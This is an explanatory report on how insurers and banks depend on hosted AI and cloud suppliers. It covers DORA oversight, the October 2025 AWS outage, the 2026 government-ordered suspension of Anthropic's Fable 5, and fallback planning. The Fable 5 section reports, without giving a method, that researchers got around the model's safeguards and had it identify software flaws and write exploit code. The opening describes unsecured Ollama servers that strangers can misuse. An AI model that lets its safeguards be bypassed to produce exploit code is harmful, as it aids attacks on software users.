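A poorly maintained self-hosted model can be less secure than a hosted one. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for open-weight models. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, so a stranger who finds such a computer can often use the model at the owner's expense. If the model can search the owner's files, the stranger may be able to use it to get their contents, though earlier prompts aren't necessarily exposed.

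## The EU's supervision of cloud suppliers to finance

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required insurers, banks and other financial firms to plan for the failure or withdrawal of technology suppliers, including providers of hosted AI models. DORA treats dependence on these suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system, so it also lets supervisors examine the most important ones directly.

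### What DORA asks of an insurer

DORA sets its strictest rules for services that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. An AI assistant that only drafts an insurer's internal memos would probably not support such a function, but one that helps decide claims probably would, and the insurer would then have several duties.

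- Register. The insurer lists its contracts with technology suppliers and, for a critical service, the subcontractors behind them. If it buys the assistant from a software firm, the register should also show the inference provider and the cloud company.
- Contract. The terms have to cover audits, incident notices, subcontracting, the return or deletion of data, and the insurer's right to leave, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026).
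- Tests. The insurer tests the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Larger firms also have testers imitate a real attack, normally every three years.
- Incident reports. Once the insurer classifies an incident as major, it has four hours to send its supervisor a first report.
- Exit plan. The insurer keeps a tested plan for moving the service to another supplier or taking it back in-house.

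Compliance is still uneven. According to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026), Malta's financial regulator reported in October 2026 that some firms had included only part of the required terms in their supplier contracts, and that a few had no formal contract. A firm's exit plan is of little use if its supplier has not agreed to return the data.

### Who is on the list of critical suppliers

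The three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. A supplier must meet all four of DORA's criteria. Reed Smith (2025) describes the first three as the effect of a large failure of the supplier on financial services, the importance of the firms that rely on it, and how heavily they rely on it. The fourth is how hard the supplier would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor also counts, so a cloud company can become critical partly through software firms that rent its machines.

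To designate critical suppliers, the European Supervisory Authorities began with the registers that firms had submitted, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then applied a two-step method. According to Global Relay's *DORA regulation outlining process for identifying critical ICT third-parties published*, the authorities first use minimum thresholds to select suppliers that support critical functions widely enough, then examine those suppliers in more detail.

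The first list of critical providers, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 names. They include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025). The others include data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not on the list, and neither are CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, whose faulty updates disrupted many organisations in 2024 and 2025.

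Whether a designated company supplies a hosted model can therefore depend on where the insurer buys it. If the insurer gets Claude through AWS, supervisors can examine the machines and software that deliver it. If the insurer buys the model directly from Anthropic, supervisors can reach Anthropic only through the insurer's contract, although they may still oversee a cloud company that Anthropic uses.

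### What the supervisors can do, and what they did in 2026

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

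No such penalty applies to a supplier that cooperates but rejects a recommendation. It has to explain its reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is hard to carry out against a supplier like AWS, because forcing many banks to leave at once could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The overseer's practical influence probably comes more from inspections and from customers who ask about the findings.

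On 12 January 2026 the EU authorities agreed with British regulators to share information and coordinate inspections. The agreement isn't binding, and EU inspectors need a supplier's consent to enter its British premises, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. The EU authorities have also set up joint examination teams for the designated suppliers. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2026) reports that the registers have already led firms to renegotiate contracts.

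In June the authorities published their first annual count of major incidents. Financial firms reported 3,383 for 2025, of which about 29% (roughly 980) began with a failure at an outside supplier and about 10% (roughly 340) concerned cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). These figures support DORA's attention to ordinary faults as well as attacks. The number of separate supplier failures was probably much lower than 980, because one outage that hits 50 banks can produce 50 reports. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.

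On 31 July the authorities set out how they expect financial firms to manage the risks of the most capable AI models. They asked firms to improve prevention and detection but placed no new duties on AI suppliers. DORA will therefore affect model developers outside the list mainly by leading their customers to ask them more questions.

### One fault in Virginia

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, a month before it joined the list. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), an automated system emptied DynamoDB's DNS entry for the northern Virginia region.

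1. A planning program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses the entry should contain. Three other programs, working independently, put the plans into effect.
2. One of the three ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but did not check again.
3. A second program installed a much newer plan. The slow one then overwrote this with its old plan.
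4. The second program ran its usual clean-up, which deletes old plans. It deleted the plan now in use, and all the addresses disappeared.

Amazon had three programs so that the system would survive if one failed, but the fault came from two of them working at the same time. The automation couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

They restored the addresses in under three hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. Pacific time. While the database was unreachable, the system that starts new virtual machines lost its links with many physical servers. It then tried to re-establish so many links at once that they expired before it could finish. New machines waited hours for their network settings, and automatic health checks took working equipment out of service. Some customers' data warehouses did not recover until the next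 morning.

AWS doesn't name the customers affected. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS the same day. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also failed for many users. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so a model loaded on one could keep running, but only if the systems around it didn't need the database or an additional machine.

The outage set off a debate about using several regions or leaving the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though they lagged behind. A second region gave only partial protection, because some functions in other regions relied on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's Redshift data warehouse anywhere in the world could not run queries with their usual Amazon credentials.

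DORA's inspectors would have had little chance of finding the timing fault, which Amazon's own engineers had missed. But they might have found that AWS had no established procedure for recovering the system that starts virtual machines, since an inspector could reasonably ask how a supplier would restart each essential system after a long interruption. About four fifths of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault, so such a procedure could have saved customers many hours.

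### When access ends by decision

A hosted service can also stop while all its machines are working. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

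Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could do the same. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to "address the risks", according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique, so the two sides could agree on the remedy without agreeing that the order had been necessary.

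The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Anthropic also sold the model through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but an insurer with contracts at all three would still have lost access to it. Better identity checks would not have helped most European customers either, because the order targeted foreigners.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor moved more slowly. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November, using a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It then extended the deadline, and in early December it agreed to keep supplying the product, by then renamed Grok Build (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned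 Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Cursor was in a fairly strong position throughout because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic.

Providers also routinely retire old models. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and o3, including versions that customers had fine-tuned, to stop working in its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

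| Withdrawal | Who decided | Notice | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US government for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else | Hours | No access for 18 days |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days | None in the end |
| GPT-5 and o3 | OpenAI | Six months | Permanent loss, including fine-tuned versions |

DORA suits the slower cases because it requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, when the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves. But a contract can't delay a government order that takes effect at once, and an EU supervisor can't overrule an order from the US government. In that case, the insurer would need a substitute that already worked.

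### Two vendors, one cloud

There are few substitute suppliers. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and market shares for models change quickly, so its figures are less reliable than Synergy's. Neither estimate is specific to finance.

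Two model vendors can also depend on the same cloud. An insurer could buy Claude and an OpenAI model through Amazon's Bedrock service, using one account and one region. A fault in that region could then cut off both models.

To calculate the difference with invented figures, suppose each vendor is down 0.5% of the time through its own faults, each cloud is down 0.1% of the time, and all these failures are independent.

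| Arrangement | Time per year with no model available |
|---|---|
| One vendor | 52 hours |
| Two vendors on one cloud | 9 hours |
| Two vendors on separate clouds | 19 minutes |

A second vendor on the same cloud still protects against the first vendor's own faults, but it does almost nothing about faults in the cloud itself, which account for nearly all of the remaining nine hours.

Vendors on separate clouds can still share other risks. When the US government restricted Fable 5, it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A European bank that uses one American vendor as a backup for another could lose access to the newest models of both. A European vendor, or an open-weight model hosted in Europe, would reduce that risk but might perform worse.

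### What a second supplier costs

The insurer has to negotiate a second contract, adapt its prompts and check that the second model makes acceptable decisions on its claims. It has to repeat the checks whenever either model changes. These costs are hardest on small firms, which have fewer requests to spread them over.

A second supplier can also expose more data. If each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a breach that reveals the insurer's claim files, sending the files to both raises the chance of at least one breach to almost 2%. The insurer can avoid most of the added risk by keeping the second supplier on standby, testing it with invented claims and sending real ones only in an emergency. It should also keep the standby's access key outside the gateway that holds the first supplier's key.

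The standby may be overloaded just when the insurer needs it. On Menlo's figures, if Anthropic failed and all its customers turned to OpenAI, demand there would rise by almost 150%. Each customer's exit plan could look sound but fail because the others had made the same one. A single firm can't see this overlap, but supervisors might, since firms are asked to name alternative suppliers for critical services in their DORA registers. Comparing those entries would be one of the most valuable uses of the registers.

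For many tasks, a fallback cheaper than a second supplier may be enough. Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension of Fable 5, so a customer who had tested Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched to it within the same account. The insurer's staff could also decide urgent claims themselves for a few days, provided they could still open the files. A second supplier is easier to justify for a service that must respond within seconds, such as fraud checks on payments.

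### Britain, the Financial Stability Board and the AI Act

Britain's regime for critical third parties is narrower than DORA but gives its regulators stronger formal powers. The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026, 18 months after the rules came into force. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). British regulators can make and enforce rules for them, whereas the EU's overseers can only recommend changes. According to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), the powers cover only services to the financial sector, and banks and insurers remain responsible for their own suppliers.

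No specialist AI company is on the British list either. Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government may need to add particular AI firms as finance uses them more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, can't impose rules on suppliers. In its 2024 report on AI, it named dependence on a few outside suppliers as one of the main dangers to financial stability. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this dependence, and it suggested indicators they could use. This work matters because a bank's AI supplier is often outside the country that supervises the bank.

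The EU's AI Act covers the model developers that DORA's list omits. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty is meant to prevent theft, leaks and misuse of the model, and applies whoever the customers are. It doesn't require the developer to keep the service running, so a company could withdraw a model overnight without breaching it.

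| | Reaches AI model developers directly | Addresses outages | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Only if designated | Yes | Recommendations don't bind suppliers |
| UK regime | Only if designated | Yes | Four suppliers so far |
| Financial Stability Board | No | Yes, through advice | No power over suppliers |
| AI Act's cybersecurity duty | Yes, for the largest models | No | Concerns security, not continuity |

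### Whether designation protects the largest suppliers

Critics of designation worry that it could strengthen the companies it is meant to control. A cautious bank may treat designation as a sign of approval and choose AWS over a smaller cloud company for that reason. Large suppliers can also spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers. All four companies on the British list welcomed their designation, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026), and DORA lets a supplier that isn't on the EU list apply to join it. Both facts suggest that suppliers see some benefit in designation, though they don't prove that it brings in customers.

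Designated suppliers pay fees and face inspections that smaller rivals avoid, and the British rules forbid them to present their designation as a regulator's endorsement. The contract terms that DORA requires are a heavier burden on small suppliers, because they apply whether or not a supplier is designated. A small AI company may have to accept audits and penetration tests from its first bank customer before it has the staff to handle them.

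Both regimes are too new to show an effect on market shares, and the largest cloud companies dominated before either began. Standard contract terms and shared audits, in which several banks accept one inspection, would lower small suppliers' costs without weakening the checks. Supervisors could also require designated companies to make it easier for customers to move their data and models elsewhere, which would improve both exit plans and competition.
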